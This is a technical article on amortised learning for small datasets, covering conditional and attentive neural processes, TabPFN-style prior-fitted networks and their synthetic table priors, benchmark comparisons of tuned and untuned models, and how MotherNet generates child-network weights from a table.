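*Characterizing the Representational Capacity of Neural Processes* (Young, 2026) gives a small example of the weakness of averaging. Suppose the encoder outputs each context point $(x, y)$ unchanged. The points (0, 1) and (2, 1) lie on a flat line, and the points (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 1.5) lie on a rising one. Both sets average to (1, 1), so no decoder can give them different predictions.

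An encoder that also outputs $xy$ would separate these two contexts. But Young proves that, for data with one input, any encoder with $d$ outputs has such collisions once contexts contain more than $d/2$ points. The encoder in the original experiment outputs 128 numbers, so it has collisions between contexts of 65 points.

Some collisions are harmless, because many datasets lead to the same predictions. Least squares with $k$ features, for example, needs only the average of $y$ times each feature and the average product of every pair of features. That is $k(k+3)/2$ numbers however many rows the dataset has, or 230 for the 20-input tasks of Garg and colleagues.

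Even then, the average does not include the number of rows, which matters for regularisation. In the one-input example of the previous section, the ideal generator halves the least-squares slope when there are 4 rows and keeps 99% of it when there are 400. A CNP with the encoder $xy$ gets the same $r$ in both cases if the slopes are equal, so it cannot shrink one more than the other. More encoder outputs might indirectly indicate the count. A simpler remedy is to sum the encodings, which the general definition of a CNP permits, though Garnelo and colleagues mostly used the mean.

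The minimum accuracy lost by averaging is harder to determine for smooth curves. Young derives a lower bound in which a CNP loses at least a fraction $1 - d/n$ of the variance relative to the exact posterior mean of a Gaussian process. This fraction is half when there are twice as many context points as numbers in $r$. The bound assumes that every independent direction in the labels matters equally for predictions at the query points. Young writes that this assumption holds for stationary kernels when context and query inputs come from the same distribution, but it is implausible for smooth curves, because neighbouring labels nearly duplicate each other.

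*Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (Young, 2026), a companion paper, gives contrary evidence from a study of the predicted variance in a related class of models. The error from cutting $r$ to a finite length falls exponentially with that length for very smooth functions, and polynomially for rougher ones. A further error remains because a plain average lacks the products that the exact formula needs. Young proposes averaging products of pairs of encoder outputs, as in the least-squares example.

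Neural processes can underfit their context points. In *Attentive Neural Processes*, Kim, Mnih and colleagues (2019) trained a neural process, which is a CNP with an added random variable, on curves whose kernel settings varied from one dataset to the next. The labels had very little noise, yet the predicted curve missed the context points and the predicted noise was too large. The underfitting was milder when all the curves came from one kernel.

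Lengthening $r$ helped, but beyond a certain length training became very slow, and the error at the context points stayed above what an attention model reached in a tenth of the time. Kim and colleagues suspect that averaging causes the remaining error because it gives every context point the same weight, which makes it hard for the decoder to learn which points matter for a given query.

### Attention repairs the fit but removes the child network

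Their remedy replaces the plain average with a weighted one that depends on the query:

$$r(x_q) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i(x_q)\, v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the encoding of context point $i$, and the $\alpha_i(x_q)$ are softmax attention weights. When a query is close to one context point, the model can put nearly all the weight on that point. With this change, the predicted curves passed through almost all the context points.

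But $r$ now varies with the query, and so does $b(D)$. As with the softmax transformers of the previous section, there is no single child network to save. The model has to keep the encoded context, and the computation it needs grows with the number of context points times the number of queries.

Young proves that query-to-context attention alone cannot reproduce the posterior mean of a Gaussian process in general, because the right weight for each context point depends on the other context points. If two points nearly coincide, for example, they should share the weight that one of them alone would get. *The Neural Process Family* (2022), a survey, reports that attentive models still tend to underfit, though less than the original.

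Nguyen and Grover introduced transformer neural processes in 2022. These models apply layers of self-attention to the context points before the query attends to them, and Müller and colleagues point out that they are closely related to TabPFN. Young shows that a deep enough stack of these layers can approximate the exact posterior mean. The number of layers needed rises with the square root of the kernel matrix's condition number. The condition number is large when context points are nearly redundant and typically grows with the size of the context, so a transformer of fixed depth may do worse on large contexts.

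In *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series*, Mohseni, Duffield and Wong (2026) trained all three kinds of model on the same tasks and scored them by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density that a model gives to the true labels. Higher scores are better. On periodic curves the CNP scored −1.17, the attentive version −0.84 and the transformer −0.47. On smooth curves the scores, in the same order, were 0.04, 0.09 and 0.25.

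### Inputs outside the training range

A CNP takes raw coordinates as inputs. If meta-training used inputs between −2 and 2, the architecture does not ensure that the network handles a pattern around 5 like the same pattern around 1. *Convolutional Conditional Neural Processes* (Gordon, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2019) introduced the ConvCNP, whose architecture does ensure this. The model is translation equivariant, meaning that shifting the whole context along the input axis shifts the predictions by the same amount and changes nothing else.

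To achieve this, it replaces the vector $r$ with a function of position:

$$E(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ y_i \end{pmatrix} \psi(x - x_i)$$

The function $\psi$ is a smooth bump centred on zero. The top component of $E$ measures how densely the context covers the area around $x$, and the bottom one adds up the nearby labels. The model evaluates $E$ on a grid, passes the values through a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, and interpolates between grid points to reach the queries. Only differences between inputs enter the calculation, so absolute position has no effect apart from small errors due to the grid. $E$ also avoids the fixed-length bottleneck, and its top component restores the count that the average loses.

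Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2020) measured the effect in *Meta-Learning Stationary Stochastic Process Prediction with Convolutional Neural Processes*. They trained models on one range of inputs and computed log-likelihoods inside and beyond it. Their data were sawtooth waves and moderately rough random curves from a Matérn kernel. The ConvNP in the table is a ConvCNP with an added random variable.

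| Model | Matérn, within range | Matérn, beyond range | Sawtooth, within range | Sawtooth, beyond range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive neural process | −0.73 | −1.39 | 0.09 | −0.17 |
| ConvCNP | −0.88 | −0.87 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| ConvNP | −0.58 | −0.58 | 2.30 | 2.29 |

The figures for the attentive model and the ConvNP are lower bounds, so small differences between rows mean little. Comparisons within each row are clearer. The attentive model got much worse beyond its training range, while the convolutional models hardly changed. On the Matérn curves, a model that predicts each query independently can score at most −0.84, and the ConvCNP came close to that both within and beyond its training range.

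In a similar test with images, Gordon and colleagues trained models on pictures of a single centred digit and tested them on larger pictures with several digits. The attentive model's score fell from 1.08 on ordinary digits to −0.83 on the larger pictures, and it appeared to predict a blurred average digit in the centre whatever pixels it received. The ConvCNP's score fell only from 1.21 to 1.18. A larger ConvCNP scored higher on ordinary digits, at 1.27, but fell to 0.86 on the larger pictures. Gordon and colleagues suspect that its larger receptive field let it use the distance to the image border, which helps only when digits are centred.

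Translation equivariance is itself an assumption about the data. *Translation Equivariant Transformer Neural Processes* (2024) proves that the ideal predictor has this symmetry if and only if the distribution of functions is stationary, meaning it looks the same everywhere. *Transformer Neural Processes* (2024) gives natural images as an exception, because the sky is always in the upper part. Tables of patients probably fit the assumption even less well, since a pattern among 20-year-olds may not recur among 70-year-olds.

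Translation equivariance does not guarantee a good fit, even when the data have that symmetry. In tests by Mohseni and colleagues, the plain CNP and all four attention-based models, including a transformer with exact translation equivariance, scored −0.87 on sawtooth waves. An attention-based model gets this score when it ignores the context. The convolutional models scored between 0.60 and 1.19. The test waves all lay inside the training range, so unfamiliar data did not cause the failure. Mohseni and colleagues suspect spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn slow variation before fast variation.

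Another test changed the kind of task. Models trained on simulated predator and prey populations had to fill gaps in a real record of hares and lynx around Hudson Bay, with 91 observations from 1845 to 1935. The convolutional model that did best in simulation led the plain transformer by 0.19 there, but by only 0.04 on the real record. Part of its advantage may have been specific to the simulator, though one short series is weak evidence.

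### No penalty, and still an underfit

In one comparison with per-dataset fitting, meta-training provided the protection that Müller and colleagues describe. Foong and colleagues trained a ConvNP on daily rainfall in central Europe and tested it on regions to the west, east and south. They also fitted a separate Gaussian process to each test task. The ConvNP's log-likelihood was between 4.55 and 5.07 in the three regions. The Gaussian process's was between 3.34 and 4.07, even after Foong and colleagues dropped the roughly 10% of tasks on which the Gaussian process did worst.

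The ConvNP's typical error was about the same as the Gaussian process's in two regions and 13% lower in the south, so most of its advantage came from better estimates of uncertainty. Foong and colleagues attribute this advantage partly to the Gaussian process overfitting its small context and becoming overconfident. They also credit the ConvNP's ability to predict non-Gaussian distributions, which suits rainfall.

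That protection has limits, because a CNP can still underfit its context. Garnelo and colleagues scored their CNP on the context points as well as the held-out ones, so a lack of direct reward for matching the context does not explain the underfitting. (Gordon and colleagues later kept the two sets apart.) With 1,000 known pixels of a face, the model's error was about nine times that of the Gaussian process. On images of digits, it could not reproduce the picture exactly even when the context contained every pixel.

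The pixels are noise-free, so exact Bayesian inference would have returned the known ones unchanged. The underfit is therefore an amortisation error, not sensible caution that the model learned from its prior. Too strong a penalty can cause the same underfit in per-dataset training, but tuning normally corrects it. With this many clean points, the validation loss falls as $\lambda$ falls, so the practitioner keeps lowering $\lambda$, to zero if necessary. A trained CNP has no corresponding setting, and more context does not help once encoding and averaging have discarded the detail.

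## TabPFN and training on synthetic tables

TabPFN is a transformer that predicts the labels of a table's query rows directly from its labelled rows. Hollmann and colleagues released the first version in 2022, for tables of up to 1,000 rows and 100 columns. It attends to the context rows for every query, which avoids the bottleneck of a conditional neural process, but it outputs only class probabilities, not a child network. Müller and colleagues explain that MotherNet keeps TabPFN's transformer layers and synthetic training data but outputs weights instead of predictions. TabPFN is therefore the right comparison for generated networks, because if it also works without tuned regularisation, generating weights cannot be the reason that they do.

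TabPFN is a prior-fitted network (PFN), meaning a transformer that learns to predict query labels from synthetic datasets drawn from a chosen prior.

### How to invent a table

The original prior mixes causal generators with neural networks whose weights are random, according to *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026).

The causal generators are structural causal models. Such a model has a set of variables, a graph showing which variables influence which others, and a function for each variable. The graph has no loops, so a program can compute the variables one after another:

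$$z_j = f_j\big(z_{\mathrm{pa}(j)}, \varepsilon_j\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}(j)$ stands for the variables with arrows into $j$, and $\varepsilon_j$ is random noise. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), Neuralk-AI's report on its own tabular models, describes the procedure. The program draws a random graph and random functions, then computes all the variables again for each row. Some variables become the columns of the table, one becomes the target, and the rest stay hidden. For classification, the program divides the target's values into ranges, one for each class.

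Suppose $z_1$ is random, $z_2$ is $\tanh(z_1)$ plus noise, and $z_3$ is $z_2^2 - z_1$ plus noise. If the columns are $z_1$ and $z_3$, and the label is whether $z_2$ exceeds 0.5, then $z_1$ is a cause of the label and $z_3$ is partly an effect of it. Real tables often contain both kinds of column.

Random networks are a simpler way to generate tables, and Singer uses only these in a tutorial for Prior Labs, the company that now develops TabPFN. The tutorial's program draws rows of Gaussian inputs and passes them through a network of random depth, width and activation function. It then adds noise, cuts the output at random points into two or three classes and shuffles the class names.

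Later developers have widened the mixture. TabICL added causal models whose functions are ensembles of decision trees, which produce relationships with sharp steps. Neuralk-AI removes cells from half of its training tables to imitate missing data. Since each table is new, memorising tables doesn't help the network. *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) used about 35 million tables, far more than the tens of thousands of tasks that Raventós and colleagues found necessary for linear regression, although tables in general vary much more than linear regression tasks.

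### From rows to predictions

The original TabPFN turns each row into one token, the vector that a transformer handles as a unit. It pads the row with zeros to 100 columns, rescales it and multiplies it by a learned matrix. For context rows, but not query rows, it also adds a learned encoding of the label.

An attention mask then controls which rows can draw on which others. Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues (2026), in *TabFM*, a similar model from Google, write it as a number added to row $i$'s attention score for row $k$ before the softmax:

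$$M_{ik} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if row } k \text{ is in the context} \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A score of $-\infty$ becomes a weight of zero, so context rows attend to one another, and query rows attend to the context but not to other queries. Adding more patients to the list of queries therefore does not change the prediction for a patient already on it.

The mask also makes the computation for the context rows independent of the queries, so a program can store those rows' keys and values and reuse them. Together with the transformer's weights, the stored keys and values define a fixed function from query to prediction, much as a child network's weights do. But their number grows with the number of context rows, and every new query still has to pass through the whole transformer.

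TabPFN's last layer converts each query token into ten class scores. For a table with three classes, TabPFN applies the softmax to only the first three scores. The training loss is the cross-entropy on the query rows, which is the negative log of the probability the network gives to the true label. Labels of context rows are inputs and do not count in the loss.

More recent models start from cells instead of rows, so attention can run both along a row and down a column. For $n$ rows and $m$ columns, the computation in TabPFN's second version grows as $n^2m + nm^2$. Qu and colleagues first compress each row into a single vector, which reduces the growth to $n^2 + nm^2$. The held-out loss works the same way in all these designs.

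### Why the best possible predictor is Bayesian

Each training example starts with a function $\phi$ drawn from the prior. This function generates a context $D$ and a query $(x, y)$. Let $q(y \mid x, D)$ be the probability that a predictor assigns to the label $y$. The training loss is the average of $-\log q(y \mid x, D)$ over these draws.

Now fix one context and one query input. Many functions could have produced them, so the label is still uncertain. Its distribution is the posterior predictive distribution:

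$$\pi(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \phi)\, p(\phi \mid x, D)\, d\phi$$

The expected loss on this query splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y \pi(y)\log q(y) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi(y) + \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}$$

The first part does not contain $q$, so no predictor can change it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Because the logarithm is concave, Jensen's inequality gives

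$$-\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)} \;\geq\; -\log\sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)} = -\log 1 = 0$$

with equality only if $q = \pi$. The posterior predictive distribution therefore has the lowest loss for every context and query, and so also on average. Hülskamp and colleagues prove the general version. For a trained network, the average of the second part is its amortisation error.

In the first section's example of two functions, the posterior predictive probability was 70%. Predicting 70% gives an expected loss of 0.61, whereas keeping only the more probable function means predicting 90%, which gives an expected loss of 0.76. Fitting one network with weight decay is closer to the second approach, because it searches for a single most probable set of weights.

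The loss has no term for complexity. A preference for simple functions comes from the prior instead, through the posterior. If the input columns themselves say nothing about the function, then

$$\log p(\phi \mid D) = \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \phi) + \log p(\phi) + \text{constant}$$

The sum measures how well $\phi$ fits the context, and $-\log p(\phi)$ acts as a penalty on functions that are rare in the prior.

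Suppose half of all synthetic tables use one simple rule, such as "positive above 40", and the other half are spread evenly over 1,000 complicated rules. Each complicated rule is then 1,000 times rarer than the simple one. If 10% of the labels in every table are flipped at random, each row whose label matches a complicated rule but not the simple one multiplies the complicated rule's probability relative to the simple one by nine. The simple rule is still more probable after three such rows, which give a factor of 729, but the complicated rule becomes more probable after four, which give a factor of 6,561.

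If the prior flips only 1% of labels, each such row changes the odds by a factor of 99, and two rows are enough. The noise level in the synthetic tables thus sets the strength of the regularisation, as $\sigma^2$ did in the ridge formula. Hollmann and colleagues designed the first TabPFN prior to favour causal graphs with few nodes and parameters. A network that reaches the optimum for that prior behaves as if it penalised larger graphs, even though no one specified an explicit penalty.

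### Where the tuning went

Whoever designs the synthetic tables still has to choose how large the graphs are, how noisy the labels are and how many columns are irrelevant. These choices apply to every later user.

Singer's tutorial shows what can happen when real tables differ from the synthetic ones used for training. Its small model trains for a few minutes on 100,000 synthetic tables, each with three Gaussian columns and 50 rows, and then matches or beats logistic regression on three classic real datasets. Logistic regression does far better on a fourth dataset, which describes 1,055 molecules by 41 numbers each, many of them skewed counts. During training, the model's score on the molecules rises and then drifts down, while its loss on synthetic tables keeps improving. The curve looks like ordinary overfitting, except that the network has fitted the prior too closely. Stopping early would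 help here too, but the developer would need real tables to detect the peak.

Müller and colleagues compared variants of MotherNet's architecture on the validation datasets that Hollmann and colleagues had used for TabPFN. This is hyperparameter tuning in which whole datasets take the place of validation rows, and a variant can likewise score well by luck. Qu and colleagues aimed for a diverse prior and developed it mostly without experimental feedback, partly because detailed comparisons would risk overfitting the validation datasets. The prior still mattered, because the same network did substantially worse when they trained it on the older TabICL prior.

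*TabPFN-3.5* (Jäger, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) targeted known weaknesses more directly. Earlier models had done poorly on tables with very many columns, on columns with very many categories, and on tables whose query rows come from a new group, such as a hospital absent from the context. The Prior Labs team adjusted its prior to generate more realistic tables of these kinds. They changed the prior because a model family failed on a class of tables, much as a practitioner changes $\lambda$ when a single model fails on validation rows.

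Meta-training still uses ordinary regularisation. Qu and colleagues train with a weight decay of 0.01, though TabFM uses no dropout. These settings apply once, when the large network is trained, and the user never changes them.

The order of a table's columns carries no information, yet it affects the prediction in most of these models. The usual remedy is a preprocessing step that shuffles the columns to make several copies of the table, so that the model can run on each copy and the results can be averaged. Suppose two copies give the true label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their average log loss is 0.40, but the log loss of the averaged probability, 0.7, is only 0.36. As Hülskamp and colleagues note, the log loss of the averaged probabilities is never higher than the average log loss of the separate predictions, so this step is safe without tuning. TabPFN-3.5 averages eight copies by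 default. It no longer uses several other data transformations that earlier versions needed, because its network encodes each cell in more detail.

After training on synthetic tables, a model can be trained further on real ones. *Real-TabPFN* (2025) reports that this improved TabPFN's second version on most of the datasets tested, and that the gains were larger when the real tables were bigger and more varied. The extra training moves the prior closer to users' own tables, and all users get the same updated weights. But real tables are much scarcer than synthetic ones, and developers must keep them separate from the benchmarks. Real tables also no longer seem essential, since the untuned TabICLv2, trained only on synthetic tables, outperformed a tuned and ensembled successor of Real-TabPFN on two large benchmarks.

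### How much tuning adds

If a model regularises well on its own, tuning it on each dataset should add little. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, provide the data to check this. They kept 51 of the 1,053 published datasets they examined, with between 500 and 250,000 training rows. For most models they tried the default settings and 200 random configurations, scoring each by eight-fold cross-validation. "Tuned" below means the configuration with the best validation score, and "tuned and ensembled" means a weighted average of many configurations.

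The scores are Elo ratings, as in chess. A lead of 400 points means ten expected wins for every loss, and a random forest with default settings has a score of 1000. RealMLP and TabM are neural networks that train on each dataset. LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost are boosted-tree methods, which build many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it.

| Model | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled | Gain from tuning alone |
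|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, second version | 1317 | 1346 | 1414 | 29 |
| RealMLP | 1246 | 1349 | 1569 | 103 |
| TabM | 1348 | 1455 | 1552 | 107 |
| LightGBM | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 | 244 |
| XGBoost | 1229 | 1409 | 1446 | 180 |
| CatBoost | 1432 | 1475 | 1489 | 43 |

TabPFN gained the least from tuning, as we would expect from the argument. But the measured gain is too low, because this version of TabPFN could run on only 33 of the datasets. For the other 18, Erickson and colleagues used the default random forest's result, which tuning TabPFN cannot change. CatBoost also gained little, even though it has no meta-training, so a small gain can just mean that a model's defaults are good.

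Ensembling added 220 points to tuned RealMLP, twice as much as tuning had added. This may be because averaging many fitted networks roughly approximates the average over functions that a PFN approximates in one pass.

The 2025 table does not show the strongest PFNs. In the version of the leaderboard that Jäger and colleagues published in September 2026, the default TabPFN-3.5 has a rating of 1866. TabFM has 1780 and TabICLv2 has 1565, both also with default settings. The best model that trains from scratch on each dataset is RealMLP, at 1217 by default, 1401 after tuning and 1474 after ensembling. LightGBM reaches 1404 and CatBoost 1394 at their best. (Ratings depend on the competitors, so they are not comparable with those of 2025.)

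A gap of 392 points means TabPFN-3.5 should beat the tuned and ensembled RealMLP about nine times in ten. It takes about 2 seconds to fit per 1,000 training rows, while tuning RealMLP takes about 50 minutes. *Seldon TFM family* reports that by 16 November 2026, the top twelve entries on the official leaderboard were all default configurations, for both classification and regression.

This is strong evidence that a model without regularisation tuned to each dataset can predict better than models with it. It does not show that regularisation accounts for the whole lead, because TabPFN-3.5 also has 220 million parameters and extensive prior knowledge of what tables look like, and a network that starts from random weights has neither.

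TabArena is also limited to tables for which a random split into training and test rows makes sense. On BeyondArena, a harder benchmark, tuned and ensembled neural networks still do best on tables with more than 100,000 rows, on predictions about later dates and on predictions about new groups. These categories overlap, and among tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best tuned models on later dates and new groups.

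### Fitting to the target dataset after all

A user can still fine-tune a PFN by continuing gradient descent on its weights with the rows of one target dataset, which brings back per-dataset training.

Fine-tuning made sense for the first TabPFN, whose training tables had fewer than 1,000 rows. *Fine-Tuning the Retrieval Mechanism for Tabular Deep Learning* (2023) describes fine-tuning it on datasets with up to 10,000 rows. The fine-tuned model beat all the neural networks in the comparison, even after an extensive search over their settings. It also beat boosted trees with default settings, but the trees did better than it after about ten rounds of random search.

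For later models, the effect depends on the size of the dataset. *TabTune* (2025) gives these results:

- **Under 1,000 rows**, TabPFN-2.5 without fine-tuning had the highest accuracy, at 83.5%. The best fine-tuned model, an older TabPFN, reached 83.4%. Fine-tuning TabICL or a similar model called OrionBiX on such small tables reduced accuracy by more than 15%.
- **From 1,000 to 10,000 rows**, fine-tuned versions of TabPFN took the first two places, at 86.4% and 85.8%.
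- **Above 10,000 rows**, XGBoost led with 89.1%, and the best PFN-style result, 88.2%, came from a model without fine-tuning.

The last ranking is out of date. On the 15 TabArena datasets with 10,000 to 100,000 training rows, TabPFN-3.5 now has a rating of 2293 without fine-tuning, and no tuned tree-based model or neural network exceeds 1608.

Fine-tuning can also increase a model's calibration error, the typical gap between its predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. On one benchmark in *Exploring Fine-Tuning for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), fine-tuning raised TabICL's error from 0.04 to 0.20, while TabPFN's stayed at about 0.04. A third model, Mitra, started out badly calibrated, and its error fell from 0.19 to 0.09. So fine-tuning seems to help when meta-training has left a model with clear weaknesses, but otherwise it risks undoing what meta-training achieved.

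Fine-tuning on the target rows reintroduces gradient descent and the need to regularise it. *Causal Data Augmentation for Robust Fine-Tuning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls fine-tuning on tiny to small datasets "highly challenging" and proposes adding synthetic rows generated by a causal model. The added rows made fine-tuning more stable and improved generalisation, as a regulariser would.

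Kong and colleagues' TabFM+ keeps TabFM's weights fixed. It runs the model on 32 transformed versions of the table and learns from validation rows how much weight to give each version. To keep these learned weights from fitting noise, it uses a mixture of 75% learned weights and 25% equal weights. The 25% is a regulariser set by hand, one of the things meta-training was supposed to make unnecessary. TabFM+ gains 69 Elo points over TabFM on classification and 134 on regression, though part of this comes from simple averaging and from new columns.

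In TabFM-Auto, the language model Gemini 3.8 Flash writes a program to prepare a particular dataset, then tests the program by cross-validation and revises it, for up to 96 attempts or six hours. Error fell on 41 of the 51 TabArena datasets. The median reduction was 2.1% when the program changed the table itself and 0.3% when it changed only other settings. On a dataset about aircraft noise, for example, the useful step was computing standard quantities from fluid dynamics. So optimisation on each dataset still helps, but mainly because it adds knowledge about the subject that no synthetic prior contains.

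### Getting a small network out

TabPFN-3.5 is accurate but predicts slowly. It takes 0.44 seconds for 1,000 query rows on a high-end GPU, while the default CatBoost takes 0.02. Jäger and colleagues offer two ways to speed it up while keeping the transformer. The first is to store the processed context, which brings predictions well under a second even for large tables. The second is to use a smaller model, TabPFN-3.5-Fast, which is about three times as fast and has a rating of 1780. Like TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and TabFM use the full transformer for every prediction.

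According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a user can distil the previous version for one dataset by training a small neural network or an ensemble of trees to reproduce its predictions. The exported model runs on an ordinary processor in under a millisecond and keeps most of the accuracy. Prior Labs introduced this option with TabPFN-2.5, for users who need fast predictions or whose regulators insist on familiar kinds of model.

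When TabPFN is distilled into a neural network, that network is still trained by gradient descent on each dataset, but its targets are TabPFN's predictions instead of the raw labels. Müller and colleagues built such a network as a baseline for MotherNet, which produces its small network without that additional training.

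## How MotherNet turns a table into a network

MotherNet belongs to a line of research on networks that output the weights of other networks. That research began in the early 1990s, but most early systems did not take a whole dataset as input.

### Earlier networks that output weights

As Ha, Dai and Le recount in *Hypernetworks* (2016), Schmidhuber suggested in 1992 that one network could change a second network's weights depending on context. He demonstrated these "fast weights" in small experiments with feed-forward networks. A version for recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, remained mainly a thought experiment. In 2005 Gomez and Schmidhuber used artificial evolution to find a weight generator that solved a simulated control problem.

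In 2016, Bertinetto and colleagues built something closer to MotherNet. Their generator took a single example, such as a handwritten character or an object to track, and output a network to recognise it, with no gradient descent on that example. Müller and colleagues write that its training objective closely resembles MotherNet's, which uses a whole table in place of the single image.

Ha and colleagues, who gave hypernetworks their name, used their basic design to reduce the number of parameters that a large network has to learn. For each layer, a small generator takes a short learned vector and outputs that layer's weights. Gradient descent trains the vectors and the generator together on one dataset. In a test on handwritten digits, a vector of 4 numbers and a generator with 4,240 parameters produced a layer of 12,544 weights. The resulting classifier was 99.24% accurate, compared with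 99.28% for a conventional one. This design does not amortise training across datasets, because a new dataset would require training the vectors and the generator again.

HyperTransformer (Zhmoginov et al., 2022) uses a transformer to generate convolutional networks for images. MotherNet also uses a transformer, but it has to handle tables about any subject, while most earlier systems worked within a narrow family of tasks.

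Another approach is to train a generative model on the weights of trained networks, so that it learns to produce similar weights. One difficulty is that many sets of weights compute the same function. Han and colleagues give the example of swapping two hidden units along with their connections, which changes the list of weights but not the output. A layer with 512 units has 512 factorial equivalent orderings. MotherNet avoids this problem because its loss depends only on the child network's predictions, so it doesn't have to match a particular list of weights.

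### From 423 rows to 5,120 numbers

One of MotherNet's test tables, "vehicle", has 846 rows. Each row describes a vehicle's silhouette with 18 measurements, and the label is one of four vehicle types. Müller and colleagues gave the generator half the rows of each test table, or 423 for this one.

As in TabPFN, the generator pads each row to 100 numbers, turns it into a vector (of 512 numbers in MotherNet) and adds a vector for the row's label. TabPFN treats the label as an integer and multiplies it by a learned vector, which places class 2 halfway between classes 1 and 3. MotherNet instead learns a separate vector for each class, so the numbering implies no order.

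The 423 vectors pass through twelve transformer layers. In each layer, every row can attend to every other row, so a row's final vector reflects its relation to the rest of the table. No query rows enter the transformer.

The generator then averages the final vectors within each class, so the four vehicle types give four averages of 512 numbers each. The dataset embedding has room for ten such averages, or 5,120 numbers in total. Six of the ten blocks are unused for this table.

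Like MotherNet, a conditional neural process (CNP) averages its encodings, but in MotherNet the rows exchange information before the averaging. In describing their code, Müller and colleagues call MotherNet a hypernetwork "or conditional neural process".

Like a CNP that averages, MotherNet has no direct way to count its rows. If every row appeared twice, each copy would get half the attention weight, the averages would stay the same, and the generator would output the same child network. Extra rows in a real table are rarely exact copies, so the transformer can still learn to estimate the sample size from how densely the rows fill the space.

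An earlier version of MotherNet had no class averages. It used one more attention layer to compress the whole table into 2,048 numbers.

### From 5,120 numbers to a network

A decoder with one hidden layer turns the dataset embedding into 25,738 numbers, which the program cuts up and reshapes into the child's weights. The child has two hidden layers of 512 units. Written out in full for 100 inputs and 10 classes, such a network has

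$$(100 \times 512 + 512) + (512 \times 512 + 512) + (512 \times 10 + 10) = 319{,}498$$

parameters, about twelve times as many as the decoder outputs. MotherNet makes up the difference by splitting each large weight matrix into two thin ones.

For example, multiplying the column (2, 0, −1) by the row (1, 3, 5) gives a 3 × 3 matrix of rank 1, with rows (2, 6, 10), (0, 0, 0) and (−1, −3, −5). Six numbers determine all nine entries, but only matrices whose rows are all multiples of a single row can be written this way. MotherNet's matrices for the two hidden layers have rank at most 32, so each is a sum of up to 32 such products.

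For each of these matrices, the decoder outputs one factor. Meta-training learns the other factor, which is then the same for every table. If $A$ stands for generated matrices, $S$ for shared ones and $b$ for generated biases, the child computes

$$h_1 = \mathrm{relu}(xA_1S_1 + b_1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{relu}(h_1A_2S_2 + b_2), \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(h_2A_3 + b_3)$$

Here $x$ is a query row, relu replaces negative numbers with zero, and $p$ contains the class probabilities. These shapes account for the decoder's output exactly:

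| Generated part | Shape | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| $A_1$, first hidden layer | 100 × 32 | 3,200 |
| $A_2$, second hidden layer | 512 × 32 | 16,384 |
| $A_3$, output layer | 512 × 10 | 5,120 |
| $b_1$, $b_2$, $b_3$ | 512, 512 and 10 | 1,034 |
| Total | | 25,738 |

The shared matrices $S_1$ and $S_2$ are both 32 × 512.

The shapes that Müller and colleagues print cannot be right. They give the generated output matrix as 10 × 32, but it has to multiply a vector of 512 numbers. Their three generated matrices would also contain 33,088 numbers, well over the stated total. The shapes in the table are instead inferred from that total. They fit the paper's instructions for small datasets, which remove rows from the input matrix for unused columns and columns from the output matrix for unused classes.

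The difference matters for the first layer, where the printed version multiplies the inputs by the shared factor. Every child network would then use the same 32 combinations of columns, whatever the table. If a table had more than 32 columns, some differences between its rows would be lost in every child. In the consistent version, the generator sets the 32 combinations separately for each table.

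The reported decoder size is similarly inconsistent. Müller and colleagues state that the decoder has a hidden layer of 4,096 units and 63 million parameters. A layer that wide would give it about 126 million parameters, and the stated total fits 2,048 units instead. The larger width may be left over from the earlier version, whose decoder had 124 million parameters.

The low-rank split makes the decoder much smaller. With 2,048 hidden units, a decoder that output all 319,498 parameters directly would need about 654 million weights in its last layer alone. Müller and colleagues first built generators without the split, which worked but were very large. The low-rank version was also slightly more accurate on their validation datasets.

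These restrictions limit which child networks the generator can produce. Its last layer is linear, so the 25,738 numbers it outputs are always a fixed vector plus a weighted sum of at most 4,096 learned patterns, one for each hidden unit. This architecture regularises the child, but too loosely to prevent overfitting by itself, since a few thousand adjustable directions are plenty to fit the noise in 423 labels. Meta-training determines which of the possible children the generator produces for a given table.

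### Meta-training

MotherNet's meta-training uses synthetic tables from TabPFN's original prior. The loss is the cross-entropy of the predictions that a child with weights $\theta$ makes for the query rows $Q$, not for the context $D$. By the chain rule, the gradient for the generator's own weights $\varphi$ is

$$\nabla_\varphi L = \left(\frac{\partial \theta}{\partial \varphi}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\theta L$$

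The factor $\nabla_\theta L$ measures how the loss changes with the child's weights. Per-dataset training would compute the same kind of gradient on $D$ and use it to update the child. MotherNet's training computes it on $Q$, backpropagates it through the decoder and the transformer to update the generator and the shared matrices instead, and then discards the child.

Training used batches of 8 tables at first, then 16 and finally 32, with a learning rate of 0.00003 that gradually decreased. Training all 89 million parameters took four weeks on a single A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Müller and colleagues report that training can start from random weights, though starting the transformer from TabPFN's weights can speed it up.

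This procedure never minimises a loss on $D$, so Müller and colleagues describe MotherNet as a way to build standard models without empirical risk minimisation. That is accurate for the child network, but the generator is trained by minimising an average loss over training tables. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that it could overfit those tables, which they call meta-overfitting. The danger of memorisation is small because the supply of synthetic tables is endless, but more tables of the same kind would not fix a mismatch with real ones.

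### Using the generator on a new table

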